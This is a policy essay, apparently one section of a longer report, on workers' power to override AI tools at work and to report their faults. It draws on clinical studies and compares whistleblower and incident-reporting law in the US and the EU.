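The worry about corrective action applies less to the final text, which let an employer discipline a worker for substandard care, including care that involved an override. The evidence is mixed on whether letting workers override AI systems freely endangers patients.

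Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built an AI assistant on an OpenAI model and tested it together with OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the assistant across nearly 40,000 patient visits. The assistant showed a red warning when it detected a serious problem, and clinicians were free to ignore the warning. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

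At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, but this fell to about 20% after the clinics coached staff in using the assistant. Clinicians could therefore keep the final say without losing the benefit, though training made a difference. The study found no significant improvement in patient outcomes, and both organisations had an interest in a good result.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covers more than 460,000 women in Germany's breast screening program. Radiologists read about half of the women's scans with AI support. The AI warned them about 3,959 scans that they had first judged normal. They accepted 1,077 of those warnings, and 204 women proved to have cancer. Radiologists also sent 8,032 scans for further review even though the AI had marked them as normal, which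 led to 20 cancer diagnoses.

The radiologists and the AI each caught cancers that the other had missed, but the AI's warnings were far more productive. It would take years of follow-up to learn how many of the nearly 2,900 warnings that radiologists dismissed had pointed to real cancers.

Sometimes the AI is clearly better than the person who can overrule it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group, so the doctors who had it must have passed over much of its good advice. Newer models are more capable, so this kind of mistake probably does more harm now.

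The result also appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone was more accurate.

But deferring to the AI can also go wrong. The doctors in Pakistan became less accurate when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Sepsis alerts also vary a great deal. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model from the records company Epic at a Michigan hospital. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis, so anyone who doubted an alert would usually have been right. Results were better for a different system, which Adams and colleagues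 (2022) studied at five hospitals. Patients with sepsis were less likely to die when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, although clinicians may have been quicker to confirm some kinds of cases than others.

Research on older, rule-based drug warnings measures the quality of overrides most directly. In an intensive care study by Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018), reviewers judged about 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The hospitals are right that inappropriate overrides are dangerous, but blocking every override would have prevented more than four appropriate ones for each inappropriate one.

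Overrides can improve accuracy even when the AI is the better judge overall. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, and a nurse deciding every case alone would be right in 80%. Suppose also that the nurse overrides the AI only in the 5% of cases where they can see something the system has no data on, such as a catheter. If the nurse is right in 80% of those cases and the AI would have been right in the other 20%, accuracy rises by 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.20), or three percentage points, to 93%.

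If the nurse also overrides on hunches in another 7.5% of cases, and is right in only 30% of them, the gain disappears, because 0.075 × (0.70 − 0.30) is also three percentage points. Good training would therefore teach staff what information the system lacks, and asking them for a short reason each time might discourage overrides based on hunches.

Requiring permission first, as Melissa Beebe's hospital did, is a poor way to screen out bad overrides because it also delays good ones. Hospitals could instead let overrides take effect at once and review a sample afterwards. For some decisions, such as ignoring a warning of a lethal drug dose, an immediate second opinion would be worth the delay.

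### Override records as evidence and as surveillance

A hospital that reviews overrides has to record them. These records are among the best evidence of a faulty system, because they show when staff disagreed with it, even if nobody filed a report. But they also show managers which nurses override the system most often. If managers use the records to mark staff down, as a union representative at Kaiser has described, nurses will learn to accept bad outputs, and the hospital may take the lack of overrides as evidence that the system works well.

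The Right to Override Act would have employers look for patterns in staff feedback, and would let them review how well an AI system performs. But it would prohibit sharing data about one professional's overrides, or about a group small enough for someone to infer who its members are. It would make exceptions for informing a patient about a decision in their care and for legal proceedings, such as malpractice cases.

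The bill does not define "sharing". If a manager can open a nurse's record without "sharing" it, the ban does little to prevent policing. If the word covers any disclosure inside the hospital, the ban could obstruct the review of a nurse who repeatedly ignores good alerts, because the exceptions do not mention such reviews. The hospitals' objection to AB 2575 would be stronger here.

An example with invented numbers suggests that the conflict is smaller than it looks. Suppose 100 nurses each see ten sepsis alerts a month and normally override 10% of them. An update then makes the alert unreliable for dialysis patients, and nurses override most of the alerts for those patients.

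| What the hospital counts | Alerts in a month | Overrides normally expected | Overrides after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 | 135 |
| Dialysis patients | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Other patients | 950 | 95 | 95 |

The pooled total of 135 is already unusual, since it would rarely exceed about 120 by chance. Dividing the alerts by type of patient makes the problem obvious, and neither analysis requires nurses' names.

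Individual counts are much less informative. Each nurse overrides about one alert a month on average, but about 7% of nurses will override three or more by chance, even when the system works perfectly. A manager who questioned every nurse with three or more overrides would question about seven nurses who had done nothing wrong in a normal month. After the update, the manager would mostly question nurses who happened to have dialysis patients.

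A hospital could therefore publish counts by system version, ward and type of patient, and leave out any figure that comes from fewer than, say, ten staff. A small night shift might need several months of data before its figures appear. A reviewer outside the nurses' line of management would keep the names and could ask a nurse what they had seen. The reviewer could release a name when there was evidence of harm or repeated poor care, so the hospital could still deal with a dangerous nurse.

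Anonymous counts don't show why staff overrode or accepted the output. A high override rate can occur because staff are tired of alerts and dismiss good ones, and a low rate can occur because the system is accurate or because staff are afraid to override it. To distinguish these causes, someone has to check what happened to a sample of patients, including some whose nurses accepted the output.

A new California law may limit automatic discipline based on individual workers' override counts. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) reports that Newsom signed a ban on employers relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. A human manager could still discipline or dismiss a worker after looking at their override count.

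### Who is blamed when nobody overrides

The power to override can become a liability for the person who holds it. If a nurse could have rejected a bad output and did not, the developer and the hospital can both blame the nurse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the technology and its makers.

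A fatal crash in Arizona shows how an operator can be blamed when an automated system fails. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little to prevent the inattention that sets in when people monitor automation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

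Vasquez had real control of the car, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed her job to be watching a machine that rarely needed help, and people are bad at such jobs.

Clinicians also have reason to fear blame for overriding. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when told that an AI system had detected the bleed, and 50% when told that the AI had missed it too. Real juries hear much more evidence, but a radiologist who knew of this result might well accept a doubtful warning to avoid being sued. A hospital that wants clinicians to override the AI when they disagree with it has to address this fear as well as any pressure from managers.

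California already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have barred these defendants from arguing that they were not liable because a worker failed to override the system. Without the bill, a developer may still try to blame a nurse for not overriding the system.

Workers could still have been held liable under the provision. Suppose a jury finds that a hospital's protocol was 60% responsible for an injury, the developer's model 30% and the nurse 10%. The bill would have allowed that division and barred only the argument that the nurse's 10% eliminated the other shares. The ordinary malpractice rules would still have applied if a patient sued the nurse.

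The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies a similar principle to defective products, and it explicitly counts software as a product. A manufacturer's liability to an injured person does not shrink just because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. National laws must apply this rule to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A developer may still be able to recover part of the compensation from the other party.

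It seems fair to hold workers responsible for failing to override a system only if their employer gave them the authority to override it and enough information to recognise the error. By that standard, Beebe could hardly have been to blame if a physician had refused permission and the patient had come to harm. A nurse might fairly be held responsible if she had been taught that an alert was unreliable for dialysis patients and could cancel it with one click, but followed it despite an obvious catheter.

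### Oversight and suspension under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the employer. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

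Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because a stop button is of little use to someone who isn't allowed to press it. A hospital could not properly name a nurse as the overseer of a sepsis alert and then require a physician's approval for each override. But it could name the physician instead and leave the nurse with no power, because the Act doesn't require the overseer to be the person working beside the system.

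Article 26 also requires employers to monitor a high-risk system and to suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it according to the developer's instructions may present a risk. They must also inform the developer or distributor, and the authority that supervises such products, without undue delay. The risks covered include those to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so the duty protects patients and benefit claimants as well as staff. It is broader than the right to refuse in most laws on dangerous work.

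The threshold is fairly low, since the employer needs only a reason to consider that there may be a risk. But the employer decides whether it has been met. If a nurse reports that an alert is dangerous for dialysis patients, the hospital may conclude that one case is not enough. The Act gives the nurse no power to suspend the alert while the hospital decides. A hospital could give nurses that power with a rule like Toyota's, under which the alert stops for those patients if nobody has answered the nurse's report by a fixed time.

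Because the timetable was postponed, none of these duties will apply before December 2027, and they may never apply to a private hospital's existing sepsis alert.

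## Reporting a hazard without being punished

A nurse who has no power to suspend a sepsis alert can still report it, and a hospital can deal only with the faults it hears about. As the earlier illustrative model showed, a fault is much more likely to come to light if more of the workers who notice it report it. Whether they do depends a good deal on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. An employer or regulator can change that expectation with a reporting system that does not punish the people who use it. Legislators have mostly chosen instead to give workers a remedy after an employer has retaliated.

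### How aviation collects reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain shortly before. The second airline quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) so that such warnings would reach everyone.

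Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Reports go to the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, funds the reporting system but does not learn who reported. Legislation named NASA as the recipient, and the system's director told the pilots' association AOPA that this helped to build trust.

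The FAA protects people who report hazards in two ways. The FAA's *Business Rules* explains that the agency may not use a report in enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA will also waive the penalty for many violations it discovers another way. NASA (2021) lists conditions for this waiver, including that the violation was unintentional, that the person reported it within ten days, and that they had no violation on record from the previous five years. A pilot who mistakenly strays above an assigned altitude and reports it that week would therefore normally keep their licence, even if a controller had already told the FAA.

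NASA's analysts remove identifying details from the reports and enter fewer than 20% of them in a public database. They also publish newsletters and alert regulators and the industry to particular hazards. The system has received more than 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. By the time it had received 1.4 million, NASA had issued over 6,000 alerts and had never revealed who filed a report.

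It is harder to show how many accidents the reporting system prevented. In NBAA (2012), its director credited it with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. But accident investigators had also found that crews were chatting before crashes, so the reports were probably only part of the reason for the rule.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system protects workers from their employers only by keeping their names secret. NASA (2017) states that it is not a whistleblowing system. *Optimizing Whistleblowing* (Rodrigues, 2022) describes the case of Karlene Petitt, a Delta pilot who raised safety concerns with the airline's managers. Delta sent her for a psychiatric examination, and the doctor diagnosed a disorder that other psychiatrists later found she did not have. A judge awarded her $500,000 for retaliation.

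A pilot often reports their own mistake and fears the regulator, while a nurse who reports a faulty AI alert is more likely to fear a manager. Immunity from professional discipline would help a nurse who had followed a bad alert and harmed someone, but in most other cases confidentiality would help more. Confidentiality is harder to protect on a small ward, where a manager who reads about a dialysis patient on last Tuesday's night shift can probably guess who wrote the report.

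### Better-led units recorded more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a researcher at Harvard, expected to find that hospital units with better leadership and teamwork made fewer drug errors. Instead, those units had higher recorded error rates. According to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson studied eight units at two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found rates ranging from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days.

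Edmondson compared these rates with survey replies from 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager higher for coaching had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. Another researcher, who had seen neither set of figures, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the more punitive units, who said that after a mistake she felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

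Edmondson's explanation was that staff in open units were more willing to report their errors, though good managers could conceivably also cause errors, for example by trying more new procedures. A further comparison supports Edmondson's explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because someone had reported them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors they had also found in the charts.

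Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that the data could not distinguish how many errors people made from how many were discovered. Still, the result fits what happened in the Bangladeshi factories, where workers in the committee programme told researchers about more accidents while the factories became safer.

Protecting workers from punishment may not be enough to get them to report hazards. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* surveyed about 6,000 hospital staff. Their ratings of how often people reported events had a correlation of 0.38 with their ratings of how well the hospital told staff about errors and what it had done about them, but only 0.12 with their ratings of how non-punitive its response to mistakes was. The same people answered all the questions, so a generally contented person may have given high marks throughout. Still,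 staff may stop reporting when nothing happens as a result. Colleen Taylor repeatedly reported the fault in Robodebt, and her employer kept the scheme.

### Company hotlines

Large companies usually have a hotline or website where staff can report problems anonymously. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly 2 million such reports at more than 1,000 companies listed on US stock markets. They found that companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them.

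The two professors described an earlier version of the study in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). In that version, a company whose staff used the internal reporting system one standard deviation more, roughly the difference between an average company and a fairly active one, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The researchers found no sign that heavier use led to more complaints to regulators.

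This does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because more profitable and better-governed companies used their hotlines more, and they may get sued less anyway. But the result is evidence against the belief that many reports are a sign of a badly run company. If that were true, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits.

Only 8.1% of the reports concerned workplace safety, and more than half were about personnel matters such as harassment. Someone who reports harassment usually knows that it happened, while a nurse who sees an odd alert may be unsure whether anything is wrong. Hotlines also receive few reports relative to the number of employees they cover. The *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) from NAVEX, which sells these systems, covers 2.37 million reports from organisations with about 77 million employees, or roughly three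 per 100 employees.

### Who exposes fraud

Research on people who go outside their organisation is mostly about financial wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied the frauds reported at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The details below come from a 2009 version of the paper. They read around 800 news articles on each of 216 cases to work out who had first exposed the fraud. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management had. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10% and the main stock-market regulator 7%.

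Employees did well because they came across the evidence while doing their jobs, as a nurse does when she sees a bad alert. But of the employees whose names became known, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The risk of reporting may be even higher than this suggests, since people who expected the worst treatment presumably kept quiet.

Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more fraud because of the retaliation ban in the Sarbanes-Oxley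 Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Their data covered only a couple of years after the change, so a slow effect would not have shown up.

A nurse could seek a whistleblower reward for exposing software that inflated a hospital's bills to Medicare, but normally not for exposing an alert that harmed patients.

### A retaliation complaint under section 11(c)

Section 11(c) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers from punishing workers for raising concerns about safety at work. For example, a company may not dismiss a warehouse picker for telling a supervisor that a robot has twice reversed towards people.

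The picker has 30 days to complain to OSHA, the federal safety agency. LexBlog (2026) notes that several other whistleblower laws allow 180 days, and that missing the deadline almost always ends the case, however strong it is. A picker who first spent six weeks on the company's own complaints procedure would probably be too late. The picker has to prove only that the concern was reasonable and in good faith, not that the robot broke any safety rule.

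Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* describes the next steps:

1. An OSHA investigator checks that the complaint meets the basic legal requirements.
2. The employer gives its side in writing, and the picker can reply.
3. The investigator may interview witnesses and read documents, and OSHA sometimes tries to mediate.
4. If the investigator finds no reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, OSHA dismisses the complaint. The picker can ask the agency to review that decision.
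5. If the investigator does find reasonable cause, the case goes to the Labor Department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue the employer.

If those lawyers decide not to sue, the picker cannot sue under section 11(c) either, because courts have held that only the government can. If the government wins, a court can order the company to reinstate the picker with back pay.

OSHA's figures show how these complaints end. In May 2026 the agency's website still listed 2023 as the latest year.

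| Outcome of section 11(c) complaints | 2023 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit in the complaint | 12 (under 1%) | 105 (under 1%) |
| The two sides settled | 675 (25%) | 3,443 (27%) |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 1,550 (58%) | 6,966 (54%) |
| The worker withdrew it | 451 (17%) | 2,443 (19%) |
| Total | 2,688 | 12,957 |

A little over a quarter of the workers got something, nearly always through a settlement. The table does not show how much they received or how many had a good case. It also leaves out people who missed the deadline or never complained, and states that do their own investigations, of which there were 22 in 2012, according to the Labor Department's inspector general (DOL OIG).

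The short deadline and the ban on private lawsuits may not explain the low success rate. Truck drivers have a separate law that gives them 180 days to file and lets them take a case to a judge even after OSHA dismisses it, yet only about 24% of their complaints to OSHA between 2018 and 2023 ended in a settlement or a finding in their favour. This law could help when routing software sets a schedule that a driver cannot legally keep, but it mainly covers commercial motor carriers and may not protect someone driving a light delivery van.

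The investigators are also getting busier. OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new complaints under all its whistleblower laws rose from 3,243 to 3,352, or from about 22 per employee to 29. In its 2027 budget, the U.S. government proposes moving most of OSHA's whistleblower work to another office. According to Conn Maciel Carey, OSHA would keep section 11(c) cases and 76 of the 114 staff.

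AI may also make retaliation harder to recognise. If scheduling software gives the picker fewer shifts after a complaint, the cause could be a manager's instruction, a lower performance score or a quiet month. The picker might need more than 30 days to see a pattern, and would need the software's records to show what caused it.

Section 11(c) gives less protection to a nurse who raises a concern about patient safety, because the Act addresses dangers to workers. State law can fill this gap. California bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, and it presumes retaliation if a hospital that knew of the complaint punishes them within 120 days. After the veto of AB 2575, a California nurse who reports a bad alert has more specific protection than one who overrides it.

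### California's SB 53

Legislators wrote the new AI whistleblower laws mostly for AI companies' own staff. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach.

Under SB 53, such a company may not retaliate against a "covered employee", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths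 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and give their directors and officers a summary at least every quarter.

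The monthly update is a good idea that hospitals could copy, but SB 53 does not protect nurses or warehouse workers. Even at Amazon, which builds large AI models and runs warehouses, the Act would not cover pickers or many of the engineers, because their jobs do not include assessing catastrophic risk. Within its narrow scope, SB 53 does cover systems that are dangerous but lawful, because an employee can report a danger without showing that a rule was broken.

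### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), a bill in Congress, would reach much further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. By early December 2026 there was no sign that either chamber had passed it, and like the Right to Override Act, it will lapse if it is not law by 3 January 2027.

The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It would also protect reports that an employer has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could complain to the Labor Department and take the case to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Their remedies would include reinstatement and double back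 pay.

Because the bill covers the use of AI as well as its development, it could protect a nurse at a hospital that bought a system rather than developing it. The nurse would not need to show that the alert was illegal. But the hospital could argue that an alert that is wrong for dialysis patients endangers a few individuals, not "public health". A picker with a punishing target might find it even harder to meet that test and would probably do better with section 11(c). Congress could remove much of this doubt by also listing dangers to workers, patients and customers.

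### The EU whistleblower directive and the AI Act

European law covers far more workplaces. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches they learn of through their work, including contractors, trainees and former staff. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to breaches of that Act. A nurse, a picker and an engineer at an AI company can all qualify for protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported was true.

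Employers with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person who made it within three months what they have done about it. If a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered a disadvantage, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Section 11(c) does not shift the burden of proof to the employer in this way for American workers.

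The directive's main weakness here is that it protects only reports about breaches of law. It counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, which widens the protection somewhat, but a report about a dangerous system that complies with every rule may still be unprotected. The delay to the AI Act widens this gap, because a hospital can't breach its duty to suspend a dangerous high-risk system before that duty applies. Until then, a nurse would have to report a breach of another law the directive covers, such as the rules on medical devices.

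The directive's list of subjects leaves out workers' health and safety, although countries can add it. A warehouse picker who reports an exhausting target may therefore depend on national safety law for protection. A call-centre worker is in a better position if they report software that infers staff's emotions from their voices, because the AI Act has banned this in workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

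People can report inside the organisation or go straight to an authority. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel that takes anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office reply securely. But the office mainly supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, while national authorities will usually be responsible for a hospital's alert or a warehouse's targets. A worker may not know that. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees are often unaware of regulators' reporting programmes.

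| Law | Does it cover a nurse or picker at a deployer? | Does a lawful but dangerous system count? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | Yes, for dangers to workers | Yes | In force |
| SB 53 | No | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, as drafted | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Apparently not passed |
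| EU directive, for AI Act breaches | Yes | Usually not | In force, but most high-risk duties are delayed |

### Whether legal protection makes workplaces safer

The best evidence that protection works comes from American state court rulings. US employers could traditionally dismiss people for almost any reason. From the 1970s, courts in state after state barred them from firing workers for claiming injury compensation or for whistleblowing. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared changes in injuries between states that had adopted this rule and states that had not. Courts could create the rule only when a suitable case reached them, so the timing was partly due to chance.

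OSHA must carry out an inspection when an accident kills a worker or puts at least three in hospital. The rate of these accidents, measured by counting the inspections, fell by 11–13% after a state adopted the rule, and separate records of workplace deaths gave a similar result. Accidents this serious are hard to hide, so a change in reporting is unlikely to explain the fall.

Weak protection appears to achieve little. Under the court-made rule, workers could sue for punitive damages, which can be very large. State statutes usually offered less and had smaller or less consistent effects, though they worked better where they allowed punitive damages. Unions mattered too. Serious accidents fell by about 20% in unionised workplaces, while the estimated effect elsewhere was smaller and could have been due to chance. Johnson and colleagues call the punishment for breaking section 11(c) "essentially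 nonexistent", because employers face no fine.

The court-made rule protected injured workers who claimed compensation as well as those who reported hazards, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from reporting. Other studies measure complaints more directly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers made more safety complaints to the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. The increase in complaints was mainly at firms where retaliation seemed more likely. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* found that fear of immigration enforcement deterred workers from complaining and that safety got worse.

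A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a legal remedy alone may not persuade someone to speak up. Suppose a picker sees a 10% chance of being dismissed for reporting a fault, and losing the job would cost $20,000. The expected cost of reporting is $2,000. If the law fully compensated workers in a quarter of dismissals, the expected cost would still be $1,500. A confidential channel that cut the chance of dismissal to 2% would reduce it to $400 without involving a court. A law with heavy penalties could also lower the chance of dismissal by making employers afraid to retaliate, and this may be how the state courts' rule reduced accidents.

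All this evidence concerns fraud or physical danger, and no protection can help with AI faults that nobody on the job has noticed.

### Whether protection attracts poor reports

Employers worry that protection will also encourage bad reports. Stubben and Welch mention that an employee who expects to lose their job might make a frivolous complaint to claim whistleblower protection. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30% of the False Claims Act lawsuits they studied ended in a settlement, and said that this raises a concern about meritless claims. Most section 11(c) complaints fail too, but OSHA dismisses them because it finds too little evidence of retaliation, and the hazard the worker reported may have been real.

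Other results suggest that the problem of unfounded complaints is manageable. When higher unemployment benefits led to more safety complaints, regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were sound. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can win millions of dollars, a smaller proportion of lawsuits were frivolous than in other industries. However, that comparison used shareholder lawsuits against large companies, which are very different from a nurse's note about an alert.

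It may be hard to tell which reports are good just by reading them. Welch (2021) reported that managers were more likely to substantiate hotline reports that were second-hand or contained less information. Nobody has shown that this holds for AI, where a precise description of the patient and the alert would make a fault much easier to find. Still, the finding is a reason to ask the worker a few questions before discarding a vague report.

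False alarms will still be common, as the earlier arithmetic about sound and hazardous systems showed, and most will be honest mistakes. An employer can discipline someone for knowingly inventing a fault without discouraging others from reporting. But if employers punished workers for being wrong, only those who were already certain would report, and a nurse who has seen one strange alert is rarely certain.

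## Carrying workers' reports into AI regulation

A hospital that believes a nurse's report about a sepsis alert can change its own protocol the same day. But if the fault is in the software, every other hospital running that version has it too, and they may never find out. The developer may not hear of it either, because a hospital that has worked around a problem has little reason to report it. Researchers at NIOSH, the US institute for workplace-safety research, noted in a commentary summarised by the CDC that risks in an AI system's design can stay hidden until someone deploys it, and that even then the source may be hard to trace. Reports from several workplaces would make tracing easier, since a fault that appears in three hospitals is unlikely to come from one hospital's settings.

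### Who can report, and to whom

Several systems already collect reports of harm from products or at work. Most put the duty to report on companies.

| Route | Who must report | Can a worker file directly? | Share supplied by workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, whom the employer must inform | Only as a complaint that someone broke the Act | No data yet |
| US medical-device reports | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Yes | Under 5% for everyone except manufacturers |
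| US automated-vehicle crash reports | Manufacturers and operators | Only as an ordinary safety complaint | No figure found |
| Workplace-safety inspectorates | Employers, for serious injuries | Yes | No figure found for AI |
| AI Incident Database | Nobody | Yes | No figure found |

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products. The developer has 15 days from learning of the incident, or ten if someone has died. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence. The authority has seven days to act.

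Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an employer that identifies a serious incident should tell the developer within 24 hours. If the developer does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the duty to report. The draft's interpretation of harm is fairly broad. It includes a longer hospital stay and indirect harm, such as when a doctor misses an illness because a system wrongly rated the patient as low-risk.

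However, near misses do not have to be reported. Adam Hart's patient never received the fluids, so her case would probably not have been reportable, even though the alert was just as dangerous. The draft also leaves out incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users", and a developer might try to describe a nurse's failure to override an alert as such an error. The Commission says that with a lower bar, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. That worry is reasonable, but near misses can alert regulators to a danger before it harms anyone.

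Much of the AI that nurses and pickers use falls partly or wholly outside Article 73. Under the AI Act, developers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because device law has its own reporting system. Machinery, which includes many warehouse robots, was covered until the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk duties, moved it to a part of the Act that Article 73 does not cover. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

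Most of the Act's remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators left Article 73's date unchanged but postponed the classification of systems as high-risk, so the article seems to have nothing to apply to before December 2027. The Act required guidance by August 2025, but there was no sign of a final version by early December 2026.

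Workers can also complain to the authority themselves. Under Article 85, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, anyone who has grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain, so an agency nurse or a courier has the same right as an employee. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not require it to reply. A complaint must also allege an infringement, which is difficult while most high-risk duties are on hold. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls individuals' complaints essential to enforcement, yet in April 2026 its list of national contact points was blank for 19 of the 27 member states.

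### Medical-device reports in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has far more experience of this, receives over two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days but do not have to report malfunctions, according to the trade guide MedDeviceGuide. A hospital that catches a faulty alert before it hurts anyone therefore does not have to report it. The reporting rules do not cover some hospital software, because US law does not treat certain tools that support clinicians' decisions as devices.

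Nurses can report directly to the FDA, but few people do. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of reports, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, in its account of a BMJ study. Between 1997 and 2018, nurses reported directly nearly three times as often as physicians.

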